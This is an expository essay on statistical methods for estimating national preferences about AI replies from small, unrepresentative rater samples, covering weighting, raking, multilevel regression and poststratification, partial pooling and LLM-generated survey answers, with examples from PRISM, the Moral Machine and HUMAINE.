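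Raking matches the totals for age and for gender, but not necessarily their combinations. If each of the four groups is a quarter of the population, each should have 15 units of weight, but older women end up with 12.8. This happens because raking preserves the pattern in the sample, where women are scarcer among older raters than among younger ones. The error is harmless if the effect of gender on preferences is the same at every age. If older women have distinctive preferences, the estimate will be slightly wrong, and correcting it requires a table of the combinations.

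American political pollsters have good population figures and can match many characteristics at once. *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Monthly U.S. Politics Poll, February 2026 Wave* (Morris, 2026) describes a survey of 1,566 adults weighted by age, ethnicity, sex, income, education, region and whether people live in a metropolitan area. The weights also match benchmarks for party support and votes in the 2024 election. The published margin of error is 2.5 points, the same as for an unweighted random sample of that size, so it includes almost no allowance for the precision lost to weighting.

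### Empty cells and very large weights

Crossing characteristics produces more cells than a small sample can fill. Six age bands, two genders and four levels of education make 48 cells. If these were equally common in the population, a random sample of 40 people would leave about 21 of them empty. An empty cell has no raters to weight, so poststratification has no estimate to use for it.

The usual remedy is to merge cells, which assumes that the people in them have similar preferences. Suppose the sample in the example had no older women, and the analyst merged them with older men. If 30% of older men and 50% of older women prefer A, the estimate for the merged group will be 30%, but the true figure is 40%. Since older people are half the population, the country estimate will be five points too low. Merging is safest when other evidence shows that the cells are alike, and neighbouring age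 bands are often a reasonable choice.

Merging groups can also conceal an imbalance. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM's British sample matched the census better when they combined people aged 55 to 64 with people aged 65 and over. The younger band had too many white raters and the older band too few, so the errors partly cancelled.

When a cell has only one or two raters, their weights can be very large. Many analysts trim such weights by setting a maximum and sharing the excess among the other raters. In the example with 48 younger and 12 older raters, a maximum of 2 would reduce each older rater's weight from 2.5 to 2 and raise each younger rater's from 0.625 to 0.75.

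| Method | Average estimate (truth 50%) | Effective sample size | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No weights | 56% | 60 | 8.7 points |
| Weights trimmed at 2 | 52% | 48 | 7.3 points |
| Full weights | 50% | 38.4 | 7.9 points |

Trimming leaves two points of bias but has the lowest total error of the three. It would do slightly worse than full weighting if the age gap were 40 points instead of 20. The analyst should set the maximum weight before seeing the results.

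### How PRISM's team rebalanced its two largest samples

Kirk and colleagues paid Prolific for census-matched samples in the United States and the United Kingdom, with 300 places in each, but the samples did not match the census exactly. Cyberattacks interrupted some people's sessions, and by the time they returned, Prolific had given their places to others of the same demographic group. Prolific also gives places to other groups when the intended ones fill too slowly, as can happen with people over 65. It matches age, gender and ethnicity separately, so the combinations can still differ from the census.

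The team dropped people instead of weighting them. It first excluded raters who had withheld demographic details, non-binary raters (whom the census tables did not count) and raters without equal numbers of each type of conversation. It then calculated how many people in an ideal sample of 300 should belong to each combination of age, gender and ethnicity. If a combination had enough eligible raters, the team drew that number from them. Otherwise, it kept all of them.

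| | Recruited | Eligible for rebalancing | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 386 | 297 | 230 |
| United Kingdom | 341 | 283 | 243 |

(One passage in the paper's appendix swaps the two recruitment totals. Its recruitment table gives the figures above, and the raters' reported countries of residence agree with them.)

The procedure discarded 23% of the eligible Americans and 14% of the eligible Britons, and some groups still differed from their census share by up to about seven percentage points. The British sample still had too few people over 65, and the American one had too many white raters. Even 300 places are too few to represent every combination of age, sex and ethnicity accurately. For example, Black women aged 18 to 24 had a proportional share of only 0.83 of a place, and the pool had no Asian women aged 45 to 54.

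Dropping raters to match the population loses more information than weighting them. In the 60-rater example, dropping would mean discarding 36 of the 48 younger raters. The remaining 24 would give a standard error of 10 points, compared with 7.9 for weighting. Raking PRISM's 297 eligible Americans could have matched the separate totals for age, gender and ethnicity without dropping anyone, although it would have reduced the effective sample size.

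The smaller dataset is easier to use, because people can analyse it or train a model on it without software that handles weights. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller sample is more likely to be unbalanced by chance on characteristics they didn't adjust for, and they suggest that future work should also control for education, income and political affiliation. They rebalanced only these two countries' samples to match the census, though they balanced the sexes in most of the other national samples.

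### The Moral Machine's visitors

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a much larger project, had to deal with participants who selected themselves. Visitors to its website decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as a child or an elderly person. About 2.3 million people made nearly 40 million decisions, and the team published preferences for 130 countries.

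Rahwan (2018) states in *Reporting Summary*, a form filed with the article, that the sample was self-selected and that the team did no power calculation to decide how many visitors each country needed. The team included every country with at least 100 participants, a threshold Rahwan calls a rule of thumb. The number of participants per included country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

Most PRISM countries have fewer than a hundred people, and even a hundred is too few for a precise country estimate. Each session included two dilemmas designed to test whether visitors preferred to spare women or men. If 101 people completed one session each, they would make about 200 of these choices. Even if all the choices were independent, the margin of error on the share sparing women would be about seven percentage points.

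The visitors were also mostly men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college, and women made up only 27% of those who gave their details. To see whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues poststratified the American visitors who had filled in a survey about themselves. They crossed six age bands, two genders, five income bands and five levels of education, making 300 cells, and took the population shares from a US Census Bureau file of 15 million records. They discarded the 20 cells with no visitors, which together held less than 4% of the population, and weighted the people in each remaining cell by its population share divided by its share of visitors.

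Reweighting hardly changed the results. Only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers moved noticeably, and the five strongest preferences stayed in the same order. This is reassuring about the sample's mix of age, gender, income and education in the United States. But Awad and colleagues report in the same article that such characteristics had little effect on people's choices, so weighting on them could not have changed much. People who seek out a website about driverless cars may also differ from others of the same age and education, and this check cannot detect those differences.

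Awad and colleagues did not repeat the check for the other 129 countries because, they said, the data were difficult to obtain. In a country with 101 visitors, at least 199 of the 300 cells would have been empty. The team instead treated its visitors as representing people who are interested in the technology and likely to adopt it early. This redefines the target population, which is reasonable if readers of the country figures know about it.

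They also argue that the results agree with other evidence. Countries culturally closer to the United States, according to international values surveys, also gave answers closer to the American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the comparisons between countries contain some real information. It is weaker support for any single country's figure, because if visitors everywhere differed from their country's population in the same way, every figure could be wrong while the order of the countries was roughly right. The order could also be wrong if, say, visitors in poorer countries came from a narrower elite than visitors in richer ones.

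### What census weights cannot repair

Weighting cannot correct for differences between the raters in a cell and everyone else in it. Suppose all 60 raters in the earlier example speak fluent English, but only a quarter of adults in each age group do. Among adults who do not, 40% of the young and 20% of the old prefer A. The true national figure is then 35%. The unweighted estimate is 56% and the weighted one is 50%, so weighting by age reduces the error only from 21 points to 15.

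Weighting on English fluency would not help, because the sample contains nobody from the missing group. Education is easier to correct, since even crowdwork samples include some people without degrees. Across PRISM, 59% of raters had a degree. But if a country has 40 raters and four of them stopped at secondary school, those four may have to represent most of the population. They may also differ from others with the same education, because they chose to join a site for paid studies in English.

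Weighting can even increase the error. Suppose the younger raters are typical of their age group, with 60% preferring A, but the older raters are unusually keen on technology and 70% of them prefer A, compared with 40% of older people in general. The unweighted figure is 62% and the weighted one is 65%, while the true figure is still 50%. The error grows because weighting gives more influence to the older raters, who are the least representative people in the sample.

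American pollsters have faced a similar difficulty with politics. Pew Research Center spent years arguing against weighting polls by party or past vote. Kennedy (2026), in *FAQs about political weighting in polling and its limitations*, says the case for it has strengthened because far fewer people now answer surveys and supporters of the two parties increasingly differ in their willingness to take part. Pollsters can correct for this because they know how the country voted. Analysts of AI preferences have no comparable benchmark, since no census or election records how many people in Chile, for example, like cautious chatbots.

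A partial substitute is to ask raters a few questions from a high-quality national survey, such as questions about their AI use or trust in institutions. If 28% of the raters are very familiar with language models, as in PRISM, and the national figure is 10%, the analyst can weight on familiarity or at least warn readers about the gap.

### Why a large opt-in sample can still be wrong

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows exactly how the way people enter a sample affects its average. For any sample, if everyone's answers are truthful,

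estimate − truth = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which is 50 points for an evenly split choice. The remaining term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and preferring A. Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people choose for themselves whether to take part.

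Meng estimated ρ from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a survey about the 2016 American presidential election. For reporting support for Donald Trump, ρ was about −0.005. To show how much error such a small correlation can cause, Meng imagined a sample with the same defect that covered 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. In a closely divided population, roughly 0.95% of Trump's supporters would report their preference, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. With f = 0.01, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 50, or about 2.5 percentage points, while the usual margin of error for 2.3 million people is 0.06 points. Meng calculates that a random sample of about 400 people would be as accurate.

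Demographic weights would not necessarily help. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) retells the example with a sample that matches the voting population on every demographic characteristic. The census weights would then all equal 1, so the estimate would not change.

An analyst cannot calculate ρ from the sample, because it contains no data on people who did not take part. Meng could calculate it only because the actual vote counts became available after the election. Similar past studies can suggest plausible values, which the analyst can use to test how much a result might change.

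Suppose a country is evenly split between A and B, but people who prefer A are 22% more likely to join the panel, so the estimate averages 55%. The 95% interval will contain the true value about nine times in ten with 40 raters, about half the time with 400, and almost never with 4,000. With 40 raters, chance is still a larger source of error than the bias. But recruiting more raters from the same panel doesn't remove the five-point bias, so even a very large sample will be no more accurate, on average, than a random sample of 100 people.

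### When the answers are not genuine

Weights depend on what people say about themselves, and some people in opt-in surveys do not answer truthfully. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested an online sample of 11,114 American adults with four trap questions. Ten per cent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media site that Pew had made up. Altogether, 18% gave at least one impossible answer.

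Mercer also counted people who answered "Yes" to at least ten of 15 unrelated questions, which hardly anyone answering honestly would do. They made up 7% of all adults, 10% of those who said they were under 30 and 13% of those who said they were Hispanic. Mercer had already weighted the sample, so weighting had not removed the problem. In an earlier Pew study, the share was 1% to 2% in panels recruited by random sampling.

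People who give false answers in surveys tend to say they belong to groups that researchers find hard to recruit, possibly because this qualifies them for more paid surveys. Pew Research Center found in 2023 that the average error in opt-in samples was nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for adults in general. If a sample has too few people from one of these groups, weighting makes the false answers count for more along with the real ones. A dataset that reserves paid places for countries with few raters could create the same incentive to lie about nationality.

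The damage is greatest for rare opinions. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* discusses an opt-in poll about Holocaust denial among young Americans. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* reports that 20% of people under 30 in that poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew repeated the question with a random sample. Safety ratings can have the same error. If 2% of a country's genuine raters would call a reply unsafe, and one rater in ten chooses between safe and unsafe at random, the estimate will be about 7%.

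Screening should therefore come before weighting, but the screening method matters. After Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap question, the share answering "Yes" to at least ten questions fell to 1%. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a voter register instead raised it to 12%. Matching excluded the half of the sample who had declined to give their details, most of whom were genuine, and kept some bogus respondents whose details matched. These rates may not apply to PRISM, which recruited through a different company and required about an hour of typed conversation, but a few trap questions would still be an easy precaution.

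Because of these problems, the American Association for Public Opinion Research considers it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample, as Langer (2026) reminded its members in *Opt-in Online Research*. But without a margin, readers can't see how imprecise an estimate from 40 people is. The real uncertainty is larger than the interval by an unknown amount, so a sensible compromise is to publish the interval and label it as the uncertainty that would remain if the raters were a random sample of the population described.

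### Where the population tables are missing

A dataset covering 30 countries needs 30 sets of population figures, which vary greatly in quality. If the recruitment company does not offer a census-matched sample for a country, an analyst has to find that country's figures and weight the raters to match them.

Some census tables are too old to use for reweighting. India's latest complete census dates from 2011, because the government postponed the one due in 2021. Lebanon has not held a full census since 1932. For such countries, the United Nations' population estimates can provide recent totals by age and sex, but not the number of graduates in each age group.

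Some censuses omit the characteristic the analyst needs. The French census does not record ethnicity, so nobody could repeat PRISM's American rebalancing there. The census categories may also differ from those used for the raters. In the American data, Kirk and colleagues had to merge Hispanic, Indigenous and Middle Eastern raters into "Other" to match the census categories.

The figures most often missing from a census are those for the target population itself. If an estimate is meant to describe chatbot users, or English speakers who are online, weighting to all adults will pull the sample towards the wrong group, but few censuses count chatbot users by age and education. A large national survey can supply these figures, though with some sampling error. In a random survey of 1,200 people, a cell that makes up 4% of the population will have about 48 members, and its estimated share could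 easily be anywhere from 3% to 5%. That is accurate enough for weighting 40 raters, because the estimate of preferences from so few people is far more uncertain.

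## Pooling information between countries

Reweighting changes how much each of a country's raters counts, but it adds no information. Raters in other countries can provide some. If 29 countries all fall between 40% and 60% on a question, and a thirtieth comes out at 75% with 40 raters, its true figure is probably below 75% and closer to the others. Partial pooling applies this reasoning by moving each country's estimate towards a common or predicted value, and it moves the estimate furthest for countries with the fewest raters.

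### How far to move an estimate

Suppose the true country figures have mean m and variance τ², the between-country variance. One country's raters give an observed share y, with sampling variance s². The pooled estimate is

m + w(y − m),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the raters' own figure, and a weight of 0 gives the country the overall mean.

To find the best weight, write the country's true figure as m + d and its observed share as m + d + e, where d is its real distance from the mean and e is its sampling error. The pooled estimate is then wrong by we − (1 − w)d. Since d and e are unrelated, the average squared error over many countries is

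w²s² + (1 − w)²τ².

Raising w increases the first part and reduces the second. The total is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose the true shares have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points across countries. The table uses 50% in the formula for the sampling variance, because the observed share from a few raters gives a poor estimate of that variance.

| Raters | Observed share | Weight on own raters | Pooled estimate | Typical error, observed share | Typical error, pooled |
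| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 67% | 0.08 | 51% | 16.7 points | 4.8 points |
| 40 | 65% | 0.29 | 54% | 7.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 300 | 65% | 0.75 | 61% | 2.9 points | 2.5 points |

If the analyst ignored the raters and estimated 50% for every country, the typical error would be 5 points. With 40 raters per country, this would be more accurate on average than using the observed shares. Pooling combines the 50% estimate with each country's observed share and is more accurate than either alone. With pooling, 40 raters per country give about as accurate an estimate as 140 would without it.

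Pooling can also change the order of countries when their sample sizes differ. For example, pooling moves a country with 40 raters from 65% to 54% and one with 300 raters from 60% to 57.5%, so the second country now ranks higher.

When each rater makes several judgements, s² has to reflect the effective sample size. Forty raters who make 20 choices each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 276 independent choices, so pooling moves an observed 65% to 61%. An analyst who treated all 800 choices as independent would understate s², pool too little and report 63%.

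The result also depends on τ, which the analyst usually has to estimate from the same noisy country figures. With 40 raters making one choice each, the estimate for the country observed at 65% would be 59% if τ were 10 points and 51% if τ were 2 points.

### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Partial pooling alone does not correct an unrepresentative sample. If the raters in every country are mostly young graduates, partial pooling moves each country's estimate towards an average for young graduates. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) addresses both small and unrepresentative samples by estimating every cell with a partial-pooling model and then averaging the cell estimates, weighted by population share. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) traces the method to a 1997 paper by Gelman and Little. MRP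 has since become the dominant way to estimate opinion in places with few respondents, such as American states and Swiss cantons, as Marbach (2026) notes in *Bounding MrP*.

The analyst begins with a regression that predicts each rater's choice. A simple version for replies A and B is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + country term + age term + education term,

where p is the chance that the rater prefers A. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is zero when p is 50%, and using it keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. The model treats the 30 country terms as draws from one bell curve and estimates the curve's variance. A country with few raters therefore gets a term close to the average unless its raters answer very differently from everyone else. The age and education terms draw on raters in all 30 countries. If people made several judgements, the analyst also adds a baseline for each rater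 and each prompt.

Other facts about a country, such as how many people there use chatbots or how they answered an international values survey, can improve its estimate. A model that includes such a predictor pulls the estimate for a country with few raters towards the figure predicted for similar countries, not towards the mean of all 30. Suppose heavy chatbot use predicts a share of 56% for the country observed at 65%, and countries' true shares vary around their predictions with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 40 raters, the country's estimate is now 57% instead of 54%. With 30 countries, the model can include only a few such predictors before it begins to fit noise.

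The fitted model then predicts a share for every cell, including cells with no raters. Suppose α is 0 and the country's term is 0.2. Suppose also that the age term is 0.3 for people under 40 and −0.3 for older people, and that the education term is 0.2 for people with a degree and −0.2 for those without.

| Cell | Log-odds | Predicted share preferring A | Raters | Share of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
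| Under 40, degree | 0.7 | 67% | 20 | 15% |
| Under 40, no degree | 0.3 | 57% | 8 | 35% |
| 40 and over, degree | 0.1 | 52% | 10 | 10% |
| 40 and over, no degree | −0.3 | 43% | 2 | 40% |

Finally, the analyst multiplies each prediction by the cell's share of the population and adds up the results, which gives a national figure of 52%. Weighting the same predictions by the number of raters in each cell would give 60%.

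Older people without degrees are 40% of this population, but only two raters represent them. Under ordinary poststratification, each of the two would move the national figure by 20 points. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) treats this method as the special case with no pooling. MRP also uses older raters and raters without degrees in the other 29 countries.

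A simple pooled model requires the analyst to assume that age and education affect preferences in much the same way in every country. If age matters a great deal in Japan and not at all in Mexico, the model still estimates the same difference between age groups in both. Separate age terms for each country would allow the effect to vary, and the model can pool those terms too, but a few dozen raters provide little evidence about them.

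### When the population table is incomplete

Unlike raking, MRP needs the population share of every cell. When only separate totals for age and education exist, researchers usually make an assumption about how the two are related. Some treat them as unrelated and multiply the totals together, while others take the pattern from a survey and rake it to the official totals. Marbach proposes searching every set of cell shares that matches the published totals, then reporting the lowest and highest national figures they allow.

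In the example, half the population is under 40 and a quarter has a degree. Every set of cells with those totals gives a national figure between 52.3% and 52.5%, so the missing table hardly matters. The range is narrow because the effects of age and education are almost additive. If instead 80% of young graduates preferred A and everyone else were evenly split, the national figure could be between 50% and 57.5%.

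Marbach's range doesn't include sampling error, so the analyst has to add it. *Modeling public opinion over time and space*, a study of trust in European institutions, carries the sampling error in survey-based population tables into its final estimates.

### Evidence from European surveys

Toshkov (2015), in *Exploring the Performance of Multilevel Modeling and Poststratification with Eurobarometer Data*, tested MRP on whole countries. Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, has a representative sample in every member state, so the full-sample averages should be close to the true ones. Toshkov repeatedly drew smaller subsets, estimated each country's average with MRP and census data, and compared the results with the full sample on ten questions. The two sets of figures were generally highly correlated. This is good evidence that MRP puts countries in roughly the right order,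 but weaker evidence that it gets the size of the differences right, because halving every estimate's distance from the mean would leave the correlation unchanged.

Lipps and Schraff used the same survey to estimate opinion in regions within countries. Partial pooling with regional predictors moderately improved the estimates, but choosing a good model was difficult. A more automated method, which combines many decision trees, predicted best.

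Pooling also requires enough countries to estimate how much countries vary. Agarwal and colleagues had only three when they asked people to compare their country-specific models with the unadapted original. They used pooled baselines for participants and questions but estimated each country separately, which was sensible with far too few countries to estimate the variance between them. The adapted model won 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil.

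### HUMAINE's model of group preferences

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) applies these methods to AI preferences in HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four qualities.

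The team recruited people in 22 overlapping groups, or strata. Each country had three age bands and four ethnic groups, and there were three political groups in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. The analysis combined all the comparisons in a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. If η is the advantage of model i over model j for a particular rater, the probabilities are

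P(i wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(j wins) = e^(−η) / Z,

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν makes them add up to 1. The quantity ν controls how common ties are. At 0.22, two equally good models tie about 10% of the time.

The advantage has two parts:

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/√3.

Here θ is a model's baseline skill, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the sum of the three adjustments on the same scale as a single one. The age adjustments share a spread that the statistical model estimates from the data, and the ethnicity and politics adjustments each have their own. If age groups differ little, all the age adjustments shrink towards zero. The statistical model also uses a prior that these spreads are small, which would strongly affect the estimates for a group with only nine raters.

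For each of the two populations, the team averaged each model's adjustments using census data and added the result to the model's baseline skill. Because the adjustments add up, this step needs only the separate totals for age, ethnicity and politics, not the number of people in every combination of the three.

Preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth. Older people also declared ties more often, at a rate of 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

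Some of this movement is noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and could easily swap places by chance. But the strata were similar in size (1,848 to 2,636 comparisons each), so noise alone is unlikely to explain why age stands out. The shifts of 1.3 and 1.5 places are harder to interpret without knowing how far ranks would move if the groups had identical tastes. People could also take part more than once, and the published equations contain no baseline for individual raters, so the intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

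Prolific, the company that supplied PRISM's raters, ran HUMAINE and employs all three authors. It sells access to participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters. The data are public, so others can check the analysis. But all the participants were Prolific members, and census weights cannot correct for that.

The equations have no separate term for country, and two countries would be too few to estimate the variance between countries. A team with data from 30 countries could add a fourth set of adjustments, one for each country, and estimate their variance in the same way as for the other three.

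### An earlier use on safety ratings

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) applied Bayesian multilevel models to the judgements of 252 raters in the United States and India. The raters assessed 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The models included a baseline for each rater and each conversation, and allowed the effects of gender, age and education to differ by ethnic group. Considering ethnicity alone would have hidden some differences. For example, the gap between women and men ran in opposite directions among East Asian and South Asian raters.

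These models pooled information across raters and across conversations, but treated ethnic groups as ordinary predictors, with only weak prior assumptions about the size of their effects. Small groups could therefore keep extreme estimates. The model estimated that raters in a combined "Other" category of seven people were 2.6 times as likely as White raters not to call a conversation safe, with a 96% probability that the difference was in that direction. Pooling across ethnic groups as well would probably have moved this estimate closer to those for the other groups.

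### How much partial pooling helps at small sample sizes

*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) compared pooling with simpler methods in a test whose main design and decision rule were fixed in advance. Kim repeatedly drew small samples from a Korean media-use survey of 8,675 people, divided into 14 cells by sex and age band. Kim then estimated the share of each cell that used services such as YouTube and compared the estimates with the full survey. The table gives the average error in percentage points over 200 draws at each sample size.

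| Method | 50 people | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each cell's own average | 13.0 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Raking | 13.0 | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Overall average for every cell | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| Pooling towards the overall average | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Multilevel model with age and sex | 8.8 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

With 100 people, or about seven per cell, the multilevel model was as accurate as separate cell averages would be with about 384 people. Kim had predicted that the separate averages would match the model's accuracy by 400 people, but they were still less accurate at 800.

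Raking made almost no difference, mainly because Kim was estimating the cells themselves. Weights that match the totals for age and sex give everyone within a cell the same adjustment, so they leave the cell's average unchanged. Only an extra adjustment for education could change it. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether raking improves a national figure. The test also covers only the modelling half of MRP, because Kim didn't need to average the cells by population.

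The multilevel model's 95% intervals were too narrow. They contained the full-survey figure 86% of the time with samples of 50 people and 82% with samples of 800. Coverage fell with larger samples because the intervals shrank while errors from the model's assumptions remained. Part of the shortfall may arise because the model used unweighted answers to estimate weighted figures.

Kim also removed one cell at a time, which resembles estimating a country with no raters. With 800 people in the other cells, pooling towards the overall average was wrong by 12.6 points and the multilevel model by 4.6. The model could use people of the same age and the opposite sex, who were still in the sample. A country with no raters has no close match like this, so its estimate will be only as good as the country-level predictors.

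The fourfold gain may not carry over to countries for two other reasons. Media use changes strongly with age, so the model has an obvious pattern to fit, while the pattern in preferences between countries may be weak or unknown. The gain also depends on how much the groups differ. In the illustration with 40 raters and a true spread of 5 points, pooling helps as much as having about three and a half times as many raters, but if the spread were 20 points, it would help only as much as having about 16% more raters.

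Kim's samples also came from a national household panel, not from people who had signed up for paid studies. If the same kinds of people volunteer everywhere, pooling pulls each country's estimate towards a shared error. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated an extreme case in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied users to rate a chatbot's reply. The basic model pooled ratings across 18 topics, weighted the topics by how often they came up, and was typically wrong by about 26 points. Its 95% intervals contained the true satisfaction rate in none of 50 simulations. When the model was given rough outside knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, its intervals contained the true rate in all 50, but were about 40 points wide.

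### Does pooling erase distinctive countries?

Pooling can make unusual countries look ordinary. Suppose 65% of a country's people prefer A, while the figures for other countries have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. With 40 raters, the pooled estimate will average 54%, about 11 points too low, whereas the observed share would average 65%. In this setting, pooling reduces accuracy for any country more than about 10.6 points from the mean. If the true figures follow a bell curve, roughly one country in 30 is that far from the mean, and it may be the one that most needs its own system.

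A sample of 40 raters cannot identify a country whose preferences really are distinctive. A country observed at 65% is about 25 times as likely to have a true figure of 54% and an unlucky sample as to have a true figure of 65%. Most countries that look this distinctive are not, so publishing the observed shares would misrepresent them in order to represent the rare exception accurately. More raters would resolve this problem. With 300, the same country's estimate would be 61%.

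That answer assumes that the country terms follow a normal distribution. If a few countries are truly far from the rest, a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, is a better choice. It shrinks the estimates for ordinary countries about as much as the normal distribution does, but keeps the estimate for a clear outlier closer to that country's own data.

Kim's results support pooling for unusual groups. With 50 people, the worst cell estimate was typically wrong by 39 points under the multilevel model and by 78 points without pooling. But the intervals were least reliable for cells where almost everyone or almost no one used a service. With 100 people, they contained the full-survey figure 68% of the time in the most extreme quarter of cells, compared with at least 92% in the middle half.

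A table of pooled estimates also makes the countries look more similar than they are. In the illustration, about five of the 30 countries truly exceed 55%. With 40 raters per country, about nine observed shares would exceed 55%, but only about one pooled estimate would. Instead of counting entries in either list, an analyst can use a Bayesian model to produce thousands of plausible sets of true figures, count the countries above 55% in each set, and average the counts.

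A related objection is that a country's estimate depends on which countries it is pooled with. The country observed at 65% with 40 raters is estimated at 54% if the other countries average 50%. If the analyst pools it only with a region that averages 60%, and the spread is still 5 points, the estimate rises to 61%. The choice of comparison group then affects the estimate more than moderate changes in the country's own ratings.

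Analysts who avoid pooling models often merge a few countries into a regional figure instead, as PRISM's regional rankings do. This is a less explicit form of pooling that gives every country in the region the same estimate. A multilevel model can include both country and region terms and estimate from the data how much regions differ. The analyst should also report how much the estimates change under other reasonable groupings. If a country's estimate crosses 50% when it is grouped with different countries, readers should know that the ratings from that country alone cannot establish which reply its people prefer.

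If the overall mean is the average over all raters, a country with 300 raters counts 33 times as much as one with nine, so estimates for countries with few raters move towards the tastes of the best-sampled countries. A multilevel model with a true spread of 5 points between countries reduces that ratio to about 9 to 1. An analyst can also give every country equal weight in the mean, but the result is noisier.

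### Using answers generated by language models

A language model can predict how people in a country would answer, even where nobody has recruited raters. These predictions are easy to produce, but they may be wrong in the same direction for a whole country. The main difficulty is using human answers to work out how far to trust the predictions.

Kim tried several ways of adding answers generated by two language models, Google's Gemini and LG's EXAONE, to the Korean survey. The models had answered the questions as thousands of fictional Koreans. The table shows the average error for a cell with no real respondents when the other cells had 50 in total.

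| Method | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| EXAONE's answers as a starting estimate for each cell | 14.4 points |
| Multilevel model without generated answers | 11.1 points |
| Same model with EXAONE's answers as a predictor | 10.3 points |
| Stronger multilevel model without generated answers | 9.9 points |
| EXAONE's answers, corrected for errors seen in other cells | 9.5 points |
| Multilevel model with Gemini's answers as a predictor | 8.3 points |

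A starting estimate works poorly because an empty cell has no real answers to revise it. However many people the other cells contained, the error stayed at 14.4 points. Using the generated answers as a predictor avoids this by adding one term to the multilevel model:

γ(sⱼ − s̄).

sⱼ is the log-odds of the generated share in cell j, and s̄ is its average over all cells. The model estimates γ from the cells with real respondents. γ is positive, and helps to predict the empty cell, if the generated shares tend to be higher where the real ones are higher. It stays near zero if the two are unrelated. The generated shares can therefore be useful even if they are too high or too low overall. Gemini's were wrong by about 14 points on average.

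Kim built this combined model after seeing the main results, so it needs testing on other surveys. Its benefit also shrank as the real sample grew, from 2.7 points with 50 people to 0.9 with 800. The generated answers could not represent groups missing from their source. None of the fictional Koreans was under 19, so all the "teenage" answers came from fictional 19-year-olds.

For countries, the predictor would be a language model's prediction of the share of each country that prefers A. The analyst would have to estimate γ from perhaps 30 noisy country figures. Using a single γ also assumes that the predictions are equally informative for every country, which is doubtful if the model learned far more about some countries than others.

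In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked language models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with ratings from at least 50 members of each group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. If a group is evenly split, the average of four ratings has a standard error of 25 percentage points. An estimate with that accuracy is useful for a country with no raters, but it is much less accurate than the average of 40 ratings.

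Asking the language model again does not solve the problem. Amin and colleagues show that the average of k estimates has an expected squared error of

bias² + cV + (1 − c)V/k,

where V is the variance of one estimate's error around the bias and c is the correlation between the errors. More estimates reduce only the last part. A model that repeats the same stereotype a thousand times will give a stable answer that is still wrong. In a separate dataset of safety ratings, one language model's errors grew as the groups became more specific, and they were generally larger for smaller ethnic groups. The study did not compare countries, but the same weakness could affect those that appear least in training data, which are often the countries with few raters.

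*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) uses human ratings to correct this bias group by group. The simplest form of the correction takes the language model's average answer for a group over all items and adds the average difference between human and model answers on the items that group members have rated. The paper's method, perspective-driven inference, also learns which groups the language model predicts badly and collects more human ratings from them.

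The correction was tested on ratings of offensive comments, with a budget of 200 human ratings. Intervals based only on the language model's answers contained the human average for an age group between 12% and 53% of the time, depending on the prompt. The corrected intervals contained it 95% of the time. Telling the model to answer as a person of a particular age was not a reliable substitute for the correction.

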